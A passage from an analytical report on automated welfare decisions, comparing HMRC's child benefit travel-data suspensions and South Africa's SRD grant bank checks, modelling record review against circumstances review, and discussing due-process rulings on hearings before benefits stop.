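HMRC has published several different counts of the eligible families whose payments it stopped. The table below compares the figures as they first appeared with the series that HMRC's chief executive sent to Parliament in September 2026 (Marks, 2026).

| Position at | Eligible families, as first published | Eligible families, September 2026 series |
|---|---|---|
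| End of October 2025 | 3,673 | 2,500 |
| End of November 2025 | 14,994 | 10,800 |
| End of December 2025 | 17,048 | 12,800 |
| End of February 2026 | 13,700 | 13,700 |
| April 2026 | 14,156 | 14,100 |
| 27 July 2026 | 14,400 | 14,400 |

Part of the change reflects HMRC's progress through the cases, but the fall from 17,048 to 13,700 has another cause. Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026) summarises a letter of 13 March in which HMRC admitted recording errors. It had included cases that staff screened before any enquiry and never opened. Those families had not lost a payment, so they should not have been counted. The Public Accounts Committee's *HMRC’s anti-fraud intervention on child benefit* (2026), the web page for an inquiry by MPs, still gives HMRC's outdated January claim that it had reinstated payments in over 70 per cent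 of cases.

The National Audit Office's press release for the audit, *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce child benefit fraud*, gives a much lower number, over 8,000 eligible claimants whose payments stopped without warning. The full audit lists 8,829 people whom HMRC confirmed as eligible through its enquiries and another 5,327 whom it cleared through payroll records. The press release appears to count only the first group, but HMRC had suspended payments to both, so the total in April was 14,156.

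On the best current figures, therefore, about 14,400 families were eligible, or 61 per cent of the cases HMRC has closed, and about 9,300 were ineligible. The ineligible total was 9,600 in February and fell as claimants asked for reconsideration and supplied more evidence. Marks expects that outstanding requests could lower the ineligible share by about another percentage point.

Errors were far more common in Northern Ireland. HMRC opened enquiries into 826 families there and found 744 of them (90 per cent) eligible. There had been little sign of this in the pilot, which Athow told MPs had probably included only about 140 Northern Irish cases.

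### Whether telephone confirmation corrected errors or let people through

HMRC's results were worse in the rollout than in the pilot. To compare them fairly, the National Audit Office counted every match that HMRC investigated, including those it cleared through payroll records. HMRC confirmed that the claimant was ineligible in 54 per cent of matches in the pilot and 38 per cent in the first rollout. It found the claimant eligible, or cleared the match through payroll records, in 46 per cent of matches in the pilot and 59 per cent in the rollout. The remaining 3 per cent of rollout cases were still open in April 2026.

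HMRC attributes the difference to the telephone, which it thinks made it easier for people to confirm their eligibility, so more of them did. The National Audit Office agrees that this probably lowered the standard of evidence. If so, some of the 14,400 families may have been living abroad, because a parent in another country could tell the helpline that she was in Britain.

Letting families respond by telephone probably also corrected mistakes that a demand for documents would have left in place. The travel data had known faults, and a family that never boarded its flight has no return ticket to send. In the pilot, which had no telephone option, HMRC seems to have wrongly found several hundred people ineligible and had to reverse the decisions later. A family that gave up on the paperwork would have remained classed as ineligible.

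Based on the published numbers, the telephone seems to explain less of the change than HMRC implies. The share of matches cleared by payroll records rose from 13 to 22 per cent, while the share that HMRC confirmed as eligible by other means rose only from 34 to 37 per cent. About three quarters of the overall increase came through payroll records, which do not depend on a claimant's word. However, a generous record check can also let ineligible people through, and the simplified payroll check was less strict than the pilot's. HMRC says that it favoured the claimant.

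Removing everyone whom payroll records cleared changes the comparison. Among the rest, the eligible share rose from 39 per cent in the pilot to 48 per cent in the rollout. The telephone may well account for part of that rise, and so may the search over five years, which gave missing journeys and misattributed records much longer to accumulate. In *Child Benefit* (Tomlinson, 2026), a written answer to Parliament, the Treasury minister Dan Tomlinson said that HMRC could not completely separate the cases it confirmed through payroll records from those in which the customer gave evidence.

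These figures cannot show how many telephone confirmations were false. HMRC could find out by taking a random sample of the families it cleared by phone and checking the children's attendance with their schools. Until it does, the 38 per cent partly reflects how much proof HMRC demanded, as did the 54 per cent in the pilot.

### The second rollout

HMRC restarted the scheme in March 2026 with 50 new enquiries a week. A separate team checked the handling of every case, and staff made follow-up calls to see whether claimants understood the process. Most importantly, HMRC changed the order of the steps. It now checks payroll records first, then writes to the remaining families and gives them a month to reply while payments continue. It suspends payment only if they do not reply, and then allows another month before making a final decision.

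Several of the other changes improve the record checks. The travel data now cover ferries and the Channel Tunnel. HMRC excludes parents in Northern Ireland who travelled to Ireland, and cases where the child was born after the absence. It also now checks whether a claimant living abroad is entitled under an international agreement, so part of the rule check happens before the family receives a letter.

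The circumstances check is shorter. HMRC's first form has 18 questions for people whose flight went to the European Economic Area and 15 for everyone else, and most people need to answer only some of them. HMRC sends the long form later, to those who may be covered by the withdrawal agreement. It no longer asks for letters from schools and doctors. The standard evidence is now bank statements and travel bookings, which claimants have been able to send online since April. This spares parents a good deal of trouble, but a school letter would often be better proof of where a child lives than either of these documents.

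Advice groups had other worries about the redesigned letters. The Detail reported that one group told HMRC a month was tight when HMRC's post could take weeks to arrive. Another asked HMRC to find out directly whether the person had taken the trip. HMRC's form for destinations outside Europe now provides for people who did not travel as planned.

By 27 July 2026 HMRC had opened almost 4,100 new enquiries and closed about 650. Marks told Parliament in September that almost half of the closed cases were ineligible, compared with 39 per cent in the first rollout, and presented this as evidence that the scheme still finds many incorrect claims. It does, but the comparison is little help in judging whether the new travel data are more accurate, because, as Marks acknowledges, the 39 per cent includes families whom HMRC would now remove through payroll records before opening an enquiry. Without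 those families, the rate in the first rollout was also about half.

The new rate may also change as HMRC closes more cases. In the first rollout, eligible families tended to answer quickly and HMRC closed most of the ineligible cases months later, so the ineligible share rose from 8 per cent in December to 41 per cent in February. If the second rollout follows the same pattern, the final share could be well above half.

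HMRC estimates that the first rollout saved £60 million, but Marks expects the scheme to save less than the £350 million the government forecast in 2024. To make up some of the difference, HMRC and the Home Office propose to search for absences over a longer period, this time deliberately. They would exclude absences before the family's child benefit award and avoid investigating the same person twice for the same trip. HMRC has also tested or considered border entry data, self-employed people's tax returns, other benefit records and credit agency data. As of the June audit, it had not found another source that reliably improved its judgement of where a family lives.

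## Whether rechecking a record can find an error in it

HMRC cleared thousands of families by looking them up in payroll records. If its officials had searched the travel data again instead, they would have found the same return journeys missing, however much time and training they had.

### Two mothers with the same file

Suppose another mother, Joan Petty, flew out on the same day as Elin Marsh and settled abroad with her children. She told nobody, so the address register still lists her old house. Like Marsh, she is self-employed. An official who opens the two files sees in each an outward flight, no return flight, a British address and no wages from an employer. The official cannot tell from the files which family came home.

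The argument for seeking evidence outside the databases has four premises:

1. An entry can be wrong or incomplete without leaving any sign of this in the file.
2. Such a file can look the same as the file of somebody whose entries are complete and correct.
3. A reviewer who has only the files must treat the two people alike, because nothing in the files distinguishes them.
4. The law entitles one of these people to the benefit and not the other.

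The reviewer will therefore get one of the two cases wrong. If she confirms both suspensions, Marsh loses money the agency owes her, and if she lifts both, Petty receives money she has no right to. Checking the files more carefully would not help, because the reviewer has already noticed everything in them.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same result. The odds that a family is abroad after new evidence equal the earlier odds multiplied by a likelihood ratio. This ratio is the chance of finding the evidence if the family is abroad, divided by the chance of finding it if the family is at home. An official who searches the passenger database again will find no return flight for either mother. Both chances are therefore 1, so the ratio is 1 and the odds do not change.

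Now suppose the official rings the school, and that schools confirm attendance for 95 per cent of families who live nearby and, mistakenly, for 2 per cent of those who have left. A confirmation is then about 1/48 as likely for a family that has left as for one that lives nearby (0.02 divided by 0.95). If the chance that the family is abroad was 50 per cent before the call, a confirmation cuts it to about 2 per cent.

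Rechecking a record carefully can find some errors but not others. A voting ban with a start date and no end date is visibly incomplete. HMRC's matches included children born after the supposed absence, which anyone comparing the two dates could have noticed. Checking again later can also help if someone has added to the record since.

The third premise also needs qualifying, because reviewers know things that are not in the file. HMRC eventually found that 90 per cent of the Northern Irish families it investigated were eligible. An official who had known this at the start could have cleared them all without making a phone call and been right nine times out of ten. But she could not have identified the ineligible families, and HMRC learned the figure only by investigating.

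### Counting the errors each review leaves

People who investigate a citizen's circumstances also make mistakes, so the argument does not prove that an agency should always investigate. A simple model shows how the two effects compare.

Let *p* be the share of decisions that are wrong because the system processed good records badly, and let *r* be the separate share that are wrong because the records were bad. Record review, which here means checking the calculation and looking at the same database again, corrects a share *d* of the processing errors and none of the record errors. Circumstances review corrects a share *h* of each kind of error, but it also reverses a share *f* of the correct decisions.

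Before any review, the share of wrong decisions is *p* + *r*. Record review removes *dp*, which leaves

*p* + *r* − *dp*.

Circumstances review removes *h*(*p* + *r*) and adds *f*(1 − *p* − *r*), which leaves

*p* + *r* − *h*(*p* + *r*) + *f*(1 − *p* − *r*).

The second total is smaller than the first when

*f*(1 − *p* − *r*) < *h*(*p* + *r*) − *dp*.

In words, the reviewers who investigate circumstances must introduce fewer new errors than the number of extra errors they correct.

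In an invented example of 10,000 cases, *p* is 2 per cent, *r* is 8 per cent, *d* is 90 per cent, *h* is 70 per cent and *f* is 5 per cent. The system has made 200 processing errors and 800 errors from bad records. Record review corrects 180 of the processing errors and leaves 820 errors in total. Circumstances review corrects 700 of the 1,000 errors but makes 450 of the 9,000 correct decisions wrong, so it leaves 750. A supporter of circumstances review can point out that record review would still leave more errors here if its reviewers were better trained, because 800 would remain even if they caught every processing error.

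If the records improve so that *r* is only 1 per cent, record review leaves 120 errors. Circumstances review leaves 90 of the original errors and adds 485 new ones, making 575. The system made only 300 errors to begin with, so reviewing nothing would have been better than circumstances review. A supporter of record review can fairly argue that when the registers are good, asking people about their lives mostly gives officials chances to make mistakes.

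With the other rates fixed, the two reviews do equally well when bad records make about 7 per cent of decisions wrong. That threshold depends heavily on the skill of the people making the inquiries. If they wrongly reverse 1 per cent of correct decisions instead of 5 per cent, circumstances review is better once *r* exceeds about 2 per cent.

The examples also assume that somebody reviews every decision. Agencies more often review decisions that look suspicious or that people dispute, and more of those are likely to be wrong. On HMRC's current figures, 61 per cent of the cases it closed in the first rollout involved eligible families. Suppose that bad travel records caused all of those families' suspensions, and that a circumstances check cleared 70 per cent of them. Fewer errors would then remain after that check than after a second search of the travel data, even if the check also cleared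 every family that had really left the country.

### A second database and unequal errors

A check against another database, such as HMRC's use of payroll records, falls between these two options. Suppose reviewers using it find 40 per cent of the bad records, still catch 90 per cent of processing errors, and reverse 1 per cent of the correct decisions. The table adds this option to the invented examples.

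| Review of 10,000 decisions | Errors left when *r* is 8% | Errors left when *r* is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 300 |
| Record review, same database | 820 | 120 |
| Record review, with a second database | 590 | 177 |
| Circumstances review | 750 | 575 |

Using the second database works better than either of the original reviews when the records are poor, but slightly worse than leaving it out when they are good, because the mistakes it introduces then outnumber the bad records it exposes.

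Checking a record against a second database can reveal an error only if the second database got its information from a different source. If two agencies copy a woman's address from the same municipal register, any mistake in it will appear in both files, and comparing them will not reveal it. An employer's wage report does not depend on an airline's record of a journey, so comparing the two could reveal an error in one of them.

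So far the model has counted all errors equally, though refusing a hungry person may be much worse than paying somebody who does not qualify. Suppose all 10,000 decisions are refusals. The original errors are then wrong refusals, and the errors that reviewers introduce are wrong payments. With *r* at 8 per cent, record review would leave 820 wrong refusals, while circumstances review would leave 300 but introduce 450 wrong payments. With *r* at 1 per cent, record review would leave 120 wrong refusals, while circumstances review would leave 90 but introduce 485 wrong payments. To prefer circumstances review in the second case, an agency would have to regard one wrong refusal as more than 16 times as bad as one wrong payment.

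If the 10,000 decisions are awards, reviewers who make mistakes take money away from people entitled to it. A greater concern about wrong refusals then becomes a reason to be cautious about reopening awards.

### South Africa's bank check

South Africans have argued for several years over an appeal in which the state repeated the check that had led to the refusal. The Social Relief of Distress grant began in May 2020, paying R350 a month to unemployed adults of working age, most of whom had no other social assistance. It now pays R370 (about 20 US dollars), and the income limit is R624 a month. Damons (2026), in *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*, reports that about 8 million people receive the grant and that the government has extended it to March 2028.

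The South African Social Security Agency (SASSA) takes applications online and reassesses each person every month. At first it checked applicants against government databases, including those for tax, student aid, the public payroll and unemployment insurance. Brenton van Vrede, a SASSA executive, said in an interview for *Digital Profiteers (Part One)* (May, 2026) that tax information could be 18 months old and that employers did not always update the unemployment insurance records. He admitted that "a lot of people got excluded that should not have been excluded".

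SASSA then began checking bank accounts as a second database, at first only for appeals. If outdated insurance records listed a man as employed, his account could show that his wages had stopped.

In 2022 SASSA began using the bank check in first decisions as well. It sends the banks a list of people, and a program adds up the money that came into each account during the previous month. The bank then reports whether the total exceeds R624. The April 2022 regulations gave the bank's result priority if it conflicted with the government databases. The bank check had previously supplied new evidence on appeal, but for somebody appealing against a bank result, it now only repeated the first check.

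SASSA has since extended bank checks to other grants, including old-age and child support grants. May reports that SASSA's contracts provide for a check on those grants every six months.

### An appeal without new evidence

The regulations barred appellants from submitting anything they had not given SASSA with their application. Howson, Baduza and colleagues (2025), in *Systemic exclusion from a South African social assistance transfer*, point out that the application form had no space to explain a deposit. They argue that, in practice, an appeal only repeated the automated bank check. They work for the Institute for Economic Justice, which took the government to court together with #PayTheGrants, a social security campaign group.

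SASSA's own data show that every appeal against a refusal on grounds of means failed between June and October 2022, with roughly 0.5 to 1.5 million lodged each month. They also show that 98 per cent of 10 million appeals on all grounds failed in the 2023/24 financial year. The department responsible for the grant presented this as a success for its data checks. *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) reports that at a later hearing the campaigners' barrister, Jason Brickhill, put the refusal rate at 99 per cent and called it a "massive red flag".

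An appeal that repeats the original check on the same data will nearly always give the same answer, whether the refusal was right or wrong. The high failure rate of the appeals is good evidence that they were not testing the decisions, but on its own it cannot show how many of those decisions were mistaken.

Buhle Sibya had received the grant since 2021 and was supporting a daughter when SASSA refused it in January 2023 because the bank check had found additional income. She told the High Court that the only money she had received was R1,000 towards her mother's burial. If her account is right, another search would find the same deposit, and the program would again add it up correctly.

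Complaints about the bank check led to a different kind of review. Van Vrede said that in the early days a call centre passed these complaints to SASSA's IT department, which asked the bank's IT staff whether the program had made a mistake. He thought error was unlikely because the program only adds up deposits. He is probably right about the addition, so *p* in the model may be close to zero. But checking the calculation did nothing about *r*, the decisions that go wrong because a deposit is not the kind of money that the law counts.

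People could not easily get a fuller inquiry by going to an office. Brenda Mtshali, a widow who sells tomatoes in Soweto, told Context (*How is South Africa's welfare algorithm failing the poor?*) that SASSA had refused her more than half a dozen times. She suspected that the program had counted occasional loans from relatives, though some refusals came in months when she had no extra money. When she visited her local branch, staff told her to appeal online. The finance ministry told Context that no refusal is permanent and that officials call people in to explain their situation. That would be a circumstances check, but the grant's appeal rules did not provide for it.

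### What the deposits were

Howson and colleagues surveyed 900 poor adults who had gone without the grant in at least one month between December 2023 and February 2024. In an average month, SASSA gave an alternative source of income as the reason for 71 per cent of the refusals. The researchers judged that only 24 per cent of their respondents had means above the limit.

People who appeared eligible but had failed the bank check were asked about any money that had reached their accounts. Of the 230 deposits classified, 109 were occasional donations, many of which may have come from someone in the same household. Another 51 belonged to somebody else. One respondent's mother sewed clothes for church members and sometimes had them pay into the respondent's account. Other people had borrowed money for food or received money from a relative to attend a job interview.

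Officials cannot tell these payments from wages by looking at a bank total, but a short explanation from the applicant might let them. If they doubted the explanation, they could ask for supporting evidence. Some officials would doubt it because in 29 of the survey's cases the money did come from work, and the researchers did not know how much the person had earned.

The survey answers came from people who wanted the grant, and the researchers' employer was a party to the case. Most people who had failed the bank check said they had received no transfer, though Howson and colleagues suspect that some misunderstood the question. The survey covered people selected because they had missed out on the grant, so it cannot be used to estimate the false refusal rate for all applicants. It is better evidence of which kinds of payment the bank check misclassifies than of how often it misclassifies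 them.

Whether these were errors depends partly on the law. The regulations give the grant to people without sufficient "income or financial support". The government argued that gifts and loans counted. If so, the program was right to count Sibya's burial money, and contacting her would have changed nothing. The campaigners argued that income meant regular earnings and that financial support meant regular money that a person had a legal right to receive. A court therefore had to decide which money counted before anyone could say how large *r* was.

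### The 35 per cent estimate

The campaigners also relied on an estimate that the system falsely rejected 35 per cent of eligible claimants. The High Court included the estimate in its account of their submissions in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (Twala, 2025), but did not adopt it as a finding.

The estimate comes from an October 2021 report by a National Treasury team and the Southern African Labour and Development Research Unit, an academic research group. Officials had told the researchers that the unemployment data were more than one to two years old. People in South Africa often move in and out of work, so many of those listed as employed in the databases would have lost their jobs since. The researchers inferred from this that SASSA was wrongly rejecting 4.5 million of 13 million eligible claimants.

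The report suggested that false rejections might account for almost all refusals, so 35 per cent is not the share of refusals that were wrong. Howson and colleagues cite research from the same year that similarly concluded that SASSA had refused about 33 per cent of applications, nearly all of them wrongly. On that basis *r* would be about one third. With the other rates from the invented examples, record review would leave 3,320 errors in 10,000 decisions, and circumstances review would leave 1,375.

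Van Vrede's admission supports the view that old data wrongly excluded many people. However, the 35 per cent figure is an inference from the age of the data and the turnover in jobs, and it predates the use of bank checks for all applicants. SASSA has since said that it updates the databases more often. In August 2026 Brickhill still cited sources that put wrongful exclusion through database errors as high as 33 per cent. That may have been about right in 2021, but it is weak evidence about the current system. A random sample of recent refusals, with an interview and documents in each case, would be much better evidence.

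Some evidence also supports the government's side. In a summary published by Polity (2026), researchers say existing studies suggest that the grant is well targeted to poor households. Those studies do not show how many equally poor people the checks turn away.

### What the state defended and what it conceded

The Treasury told the High Court that any reasonable system of public benefits needs safeguards against fraud, waste and payments to the wrong people. It called the bank check an invaluable reform and said that no other method could prove individual income as reliably. It argued that without the check, the state would in effect be paying everybody. The department also called bank verification one of its most effective and accurate mechanisms.

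The argument for bank checks is stronger than the campaigners' examples suggest. Bank records show wages that an applicant might leave off a form, and banks can check millions of people every month. Howson and colleagues report that applicants for other South African grants can declare their own finances, sometimes with documents and a few random audits. Self-reporting probably lets through some ineligible people whom a bank check would catch.

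The Treasury also warned that ignoring gifts and loans could add up to R60 billion a year to the cost, enough to pay another 13.5 million people R370 a month. In mid-2024 SASSA was assessing about 17.1 million applicants and approving about 8.6 million, so it was turning down only about 8.5 million. The R60 billion estimate could be right only if millions more people applied. The judge called the government's range of costs highly speculative.

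The state's lawyers conceded in writing and at the hearing in October 2024 that the appeal procedure did not allow further evidence. They accepted that it was too narrow and that the government would need to reconsider it, so that appellants could submit new evidence and receive a complete rehearing. The Treasury used this wider appeal to defend the automated checks, arguing that it would help anyone the system had wrongly excluded and would resolve conflicts between bank and government data.

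The state was thus defending its record checks partly by promising a check of people's circumstances that its own regulations prohibited. Combining the two could still be sensible, with an automated bank check handling millions of straightforward cases and officials looking at the deposits that people disputed. But Brickhill later put the number of appeals at a million a month, so reviewing only the disputed deposits would still be a large undertaking.

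### The High Court's ruling and the appeal

Judge Leonard Twala ruled against the government on 23 January 2025, though he accepted parts of its case. He agreed that public money needs safeguards and that the scale of the grant creates a serious risk of abuse. He also allowed SASSA to keep two questions on the application form, which ask how people support themselves and how much money they received, including gifts, provided it did not treat every gift as income.

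Judge Twala found that SASSA refused people because their names appeared in government databases, without finding out whether the entries were correct or why they existed. He recorded that the parties accepted that the data was unreliable, although the department had defended the database check as useful. The government had argued that applicants should keep their details up to date, which the judge called absurd because the databases belonged to the government.

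He found a different fault in the bank check, which treated every deposit as income regardless of its purpose. Some people shared accounts or had none. He rejected the Treasury's claim that no other method was as reliable, and held that the fully automated check was unfair and unreasonable and violated the constitutional rights to equality and social assistance. He also found that the government kept using it to reduce the number of recipients and save money.

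Twala largely adopted the campaigners' definitions. Income now meant regular money from work, business or investments, and financial support meant regular money that the person had a legal right to receive. Under those definitions, the contribution to the burial of Sibya's mother would not count as either.

A better record check could apply part of this test. Several months of bank data would often show whether a payment was regular, and Howson's institute has recommended assessing income over a longer period. It is much harder to tell from a bank account whether somebody has a legal right to a relative's support.

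The judge widened the appeal by striking the word "not" from the regulation's rule that an appellant "may not" submit new evidence. But he doubted that a wider appeal would be enough by itself, because applicants would still have to wait for it without the grant.

His order also declared invalid the regulations that provided for the database and bank checks. The campaigners had offered a narrower alternative on the bank check that would have required SASSA to report within six months on how it would fix the defects, and to disregard bank results until it had done so. The evidence about deposits is a strong reason not to treat a bank total as conclusive, but a weaker reason to abandon bank data altogether, since an official could use the same data to decide which applicants to question.

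The government appealed, which suspended the order. At the hearing in the Supreme Court of Appeal on 25 August 2026, its lawyers again defended the checks. Herman van Eeden, representing the department and SASSA, said that replacing the automated process with human intervention would cause "administrative paralysis", as allAfrica's *South Africa* (2026) reports. About 15 million people were on the system, and a monthly grant needed quick verification. He acknowledged that outdated databases could wrongly exclude people, but said they could appeal and have their information corrected.

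According to Roberts, SASSA tells unsuccessful applicants why they were rejected, the applicants update the relevant database, and the appeal tribunal checks the information against database sources. This could work for a man still listed as employed in the unemployment insurance records, provided his former employer or the fund corrects the entry. It would not help Sibya, because her bank record was already accurate.

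The judges concentrated on people who could not apply online and asked why SASSA offices could not help applicants without phones. Brickhill replied to the warning about paralysis that the online system could continue, with in-person applications as an additional option for a minority of new applicants. That answers the objection to in-person applications, but reviewing disputed deposits would require much more work from officials.

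The court reserved judgment and had not ruled by 25 November 2026, when the department told Parliament that it could not finalise its plans for a permanent basic income grant until the court did.

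## The right to be heard and the agency's duty to find the facts

Lawyers distinguish the right to be heard, the official's duty to investigate, and the burden of proof, which determines who loses if the evidence is inconclusive. Judge Twala's removal of the word "not" would let South African appellants explain a deposit, but it would not by itself require an official to investigate the explanation or settle who bears the burden of proof.

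The right to be heard entitles a person to know the case against her and to answer it. The duty to investigate requires the agency to find out the relevant facts itself, including those that help the citizen. The burden of proof determines who loses if the facts remain uncertain. The agency has heard Elin Marsh when an official listens to her explain that her children are at school, and it is investigating when the official rings the school. If nobody at the school answers and the official still cannot tell where the family lives, the burden of proof determines whether Marsh gets her money.

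Officials can investigate without hearing anyone. In *YC v The Secretary of State for Work and Pensions (PIP)* (2026), a British disability benefit case in the Upper Tribunal, a lower tribunal did its own research and did not let the claimant comment on the result. The result was wrong, and the tribunal relied on it when deciding whether to believe the claimant. The Upper Tribunal judge ruled that this was unfair.

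Countries also place the burden of proof differently. De Bellis, in *Automated Administrative Restrictive Decisions*, compares how experts on eleven legal systems would treat a hypothetical tax demand. An algorithm has accused a taxpayer of fraud, although his income and tax had not changed from the year before. A German court could annul the demand for lack of evidence, and in Estonia the tax authority would have to prove that the demand was accurate. In France, the authority and the taxpayer must each prove their own claims. The taxpayer there could see the documents used against him but probably not the program's source code, because French law makes an exception for fraud detection.

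### A hearing before the money stops

The leading U.S. ruling on welfare hearings is the Supreme Court's *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970). New York City's procedure for ending welfare payments already involved several people. A caseworker who doubted someone's eligibility discussed it with them, and a supervisor had to agree before the city sent a letter giving its reasons. The recipient then had seven days to ask a higher official to review the record, and could send a written statement but not appear in person. If the official confirmed the decision, payment stopped at once. The recipient could have a full hearing only afterwards, with back pay if they won.

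The Court found no fault with the letter or the seven days' notice, but held that the city had to let recipients speak to the official who made the decision before it stopped their money. Written statements were not enough, because most recipients lacked the education to write effectively. Someone writing a statement also cannot see which points the official thinks important and respond to them, and an official who has only the statement cannot easily judge whether its author is truthful. The city also could not rely on the caseworker to present the recipient's side, because the caseworker had usually gathered the evidence against the recipient.

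The hearing could be informal, but recipients had to be able to question hostile witnesses and bring a lawyer, and the official had to give reasons based only on the law and the evidence from the hearing. The Court required a hearing in advance because an eligible person might have nothing to live on while waiting for a later one.

Justice Hugo Black objected that the government would have to keep paying people it believed were ineligible, many of whom could never repay the money. The majority accepted that the state would probably not get the money back, but replied that it could limit the cost by holding hearings promptly. New York's rules promised the later hearing within ten working days, but the Court noted a concession that officials did not keep to the time limits.

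### When written evidence is enough

In *Mathews v. Eldridge*, reprinted in the Social Security Administration's *SSR 76-23c* (1976), the Supreme Court declined to extend this rule to disability insurance. George Eldridge had received the benefit since 1968 for chronic anxiety and a bad back. In 1972 a state agency sent him a questionnaire, obtained reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant, and told him it thought his disability had ended. He replied by letter that he had arthritis of the spine rather than a strained back, and that the agency already had enough evidence. His payments stopped that summer.

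The agency had heard Eldridge in writing and had investigated his condition. He still bore the burden of proof, because the law required him to keep showing with medical evidence that he could not work.

The Court held by six votes to two that he had no right to an oral hearing before his benefit stopped. It set out three factors for deciding how much procedure the Constitution requires:

1. The private interest that the decision affects.
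2. The risk that the existing procedure will wrongly deprive someone of that interest, and the probable value of further safeguards.
3. The government's interest, including the cost and administrative work that further safeguards would involve.

Disability insurance did not depend on a person's income, so the Court thought that losing it was likely to cause less hardship than losing welfare. It admitted that the hardship could still be serious, since people waited more than a year for a decision after a hearing. The Court gave more weight to the kind of evidence used. Welfare decisions often depended on whether officials believed somebody, whereas disability decisions usually rested on reports by doctors who had examined the claimant and could explain themselves well in writing. Claimants could also read the whole file and answer it before the agency decided. The Court warned that spending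 money on extra hearings might leave less for deserving claimants.

### Applying the three factors to a database match

The US Constitution does not bind HMRC, but the same three factors help show what a person in Marsh's position should receive. Her private interest is £44.95 a week. Child benefit is not reserved for the poor, so her interest is closer to Eldridge's than to the New York recipients'. However, some of the families whose payments HMRC suspended had little else to live on.

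The risk of error here is very different from the risk in Eldridge's case. The Court trusted medical reports because a doctor had met the patient. HMRC had usually not contacted the family before it suspended payments, and most of the families turned out to be eligible. Many could have explained the missing journey in a minute or two, so asking them first would have been very valuable.

If HMRC had kept paying for four weeks while it waited for replies, payments to the 9,300 or so ineligible families would have cost the government roughly £1.7 million, assuming two children per family, whereas HMRC estimates that the first rollout saved £60 million. Officials had to read the replies anyway. The three factors therefore strongly favour giving the family notice and a chance to answer before suspending payment, as HMRC now does. They do not clearly favour a formal oral hearing, since a telephone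 call or a short form could often supply the missing fact.

Other matches would give a different result. For example, the match that ended a Hungarian childcare payment when the child turned ten carried little risk of error because it relied on a date of birth.

The test works less well for people whose cases are unusual, because the Court said that judges should consider the risk of error in "the generality of cases, not the rare exceptions". For example, a judge relying on the overall results of HMRC's pilot would not have known how much more often the travel data would mislead officials about families in Northern Ireland.

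### Facts that the program does not collect

Section 24 of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act requires the agency to establish the facts on its own initiative. The agency decides how far to inquire, but must consider everything significant to the case, including what favours the citizen. Since 2017 the section has also had a rule for agencies that use automated systems to issue decisions. If a person states facts that matter in her case and that the automated procedure would not establish, the agency must take them into account.

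Under such a rule, Marsh could write that her children came home by ferry, and the agency would have to consider this even if its program handled only flights. But she would have to realise that the ferry mattered. The rule does not give her a hearing, and section 28 of the same act lets agencies omit the usual hearing before an adverse decision if they issue the decision by automated means.

She would also need somewhere to write it, which the South African grant form did not provide. Under the German tax code, a tax return that a computer may assess without an official must include a field for information that the taxpayer thinks an official should look at. Filling in that field is a reason for an official to handle the case. This is a simple way to find people whose circumstances do not fit the program, though it depends on them recognising that they are unusual.

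In European Union law, Article 41(2) of the Charter of Fundamental Rights gives people the right to be heard before an individual measure that would adversely affect them is taken. The article applies to the EU's own institutions, but the Court of Justice applies the same right to national authorities, as a general principle, when they act under EU law. The right does not normally guarantee an oral hearing. In *M.G. and N.R.* (2013), the court held that a breach leads to annulment only if the outcome might otherwise have been different, so a person who was not heard may have to show what she would have said.

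Conticelli, in *Administrative Decisions Affecting Individuals*, discusses a restaurant owner who applies online for a pandemic bonus. The platform displays a page stating that she is ineligible, gives no reasons, and does not let her correct her application or submit another. The example comes from a real dispute in Amsterdam, where the authority at first refused to treat such an online refusal as a decision, which would have left the applicant with nothing to object to. The district court held that it was a decision and that she could challenge it. Conticelli finds that nearly all the legal systems she compares would entitle the owner to know that an adverse decision was coming and why.

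Reasons matter because people cannot correct an entry they do not know about. Galetta and Hofmann (2023), in *Evolving AI-based automation*, argue that agencies should explain in detail which information and data they used, and that human review is impossible otherwise. They observe that officials often lack the means and the time to search all the relevant databases again by hand. An official who tells the citizen what the databases contain can at least ask her which entry is wrong.

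The American law professor Danielle Citron had made a similar argument in *Technological Due Process* (2008). She proposed that automated systems keep an audit trail of the facts and rules behind each decision, and that hearing officers explain in detail why they relied on a computer's result. One of her examples was Colorado, where programmers had put more than 900 incorrect rules into the state's benefits system. Even a claimant who described her life accurately could not have exposed one of those errors without knowing which rule the program had applied, so that somebody could compare it with the law. An expert inspection of the software might cost far too much to justify for one claimant's case alone, but still be worthwhile because it could correct the same mistake for thousands of others.

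### Testing the case for hearing people

The argument that hearing people corrects errors has three premises:

1. Some facts that decide a case are missing from the agency's databases but known to the citizen.
2. The citizen can convey them.
3. The reviewer can judge whether they are true and what follows from them.

Sometimes the citizen knows the missing fact, as with Marsh's ferry journey and Buhle Sibya's burial money. But it is often in somebody else's records, as it was for the families HMRC cleared through payroll data. Eldridge probably knew less about his spine than his doctor did, but the agency found the doctor by asking Eldridge who had treated him. Hearing a person can therefore be the first step in an investigation.

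Whether people can convey what they know depends on how the agency lets them present it. In Northern Ireland, from April 2025 to March 2026, tribunals allowed 67 per cent of the appeals about Personal Independence Payment (PIP), the disability benefit, that they decided after an oral hearing and 42 per cent of those they decided on paper (Law Centre NI, 2026). For Universal Credit, the main means-tested benefit, the rates were 44 and 14 per cent.

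Claimants with a representative also succeeded more often. Tribunals allowed 72 per cent of the PIP appeals they decided with a representative at the hearing, and 51 per cent of those where the claimant had no representative at all. The gap was much wider for Universal Credit, where the figures were 61 and 22 per cent.

These differences are consistent with the Supreme Court's view that many claimants explain themselves badly in writing, but they do not prove it, because nobody assigned the appeals at random. People with weak cases may be less willing to attend a hearing, and advisers with limited time may choose the strongest cases. Some claimants also lose their chance to speak against their wishes. In *PD v The Secretary of State for Work and Pensions (PIP)* (2026), the Upper Tribunal found that a tribunal had acted unfairly by going ahead without a claimant who had asked to take part.

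The hardest premise to establish is that the reviewer can judge whether what the citizen says is true. Joan Petty, who has moved abroad, can ring the helpline and give the same assurance as Marsh. Suppose that, when asked, every family living in Britain says they live there, and 60 per cent of the families who have left say the same. If the chance that a family is abroad was 50 per cent before the call, the assurance lowers it only to about 38 per cent. On the invented figures used earlier, a school's confirmation of attendance would lower it to about 2 per cent.

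Marsh's statement that she lives in Britain is therefore less useful to the official than the name of a school to ring. An official who hears people but has no time to check their answers must either believe nearly everybody, as HMRC's telephone team did, or demand documents. The choice is less stark if the official can check one or two details.

### Why tribunals overturn disability decisions

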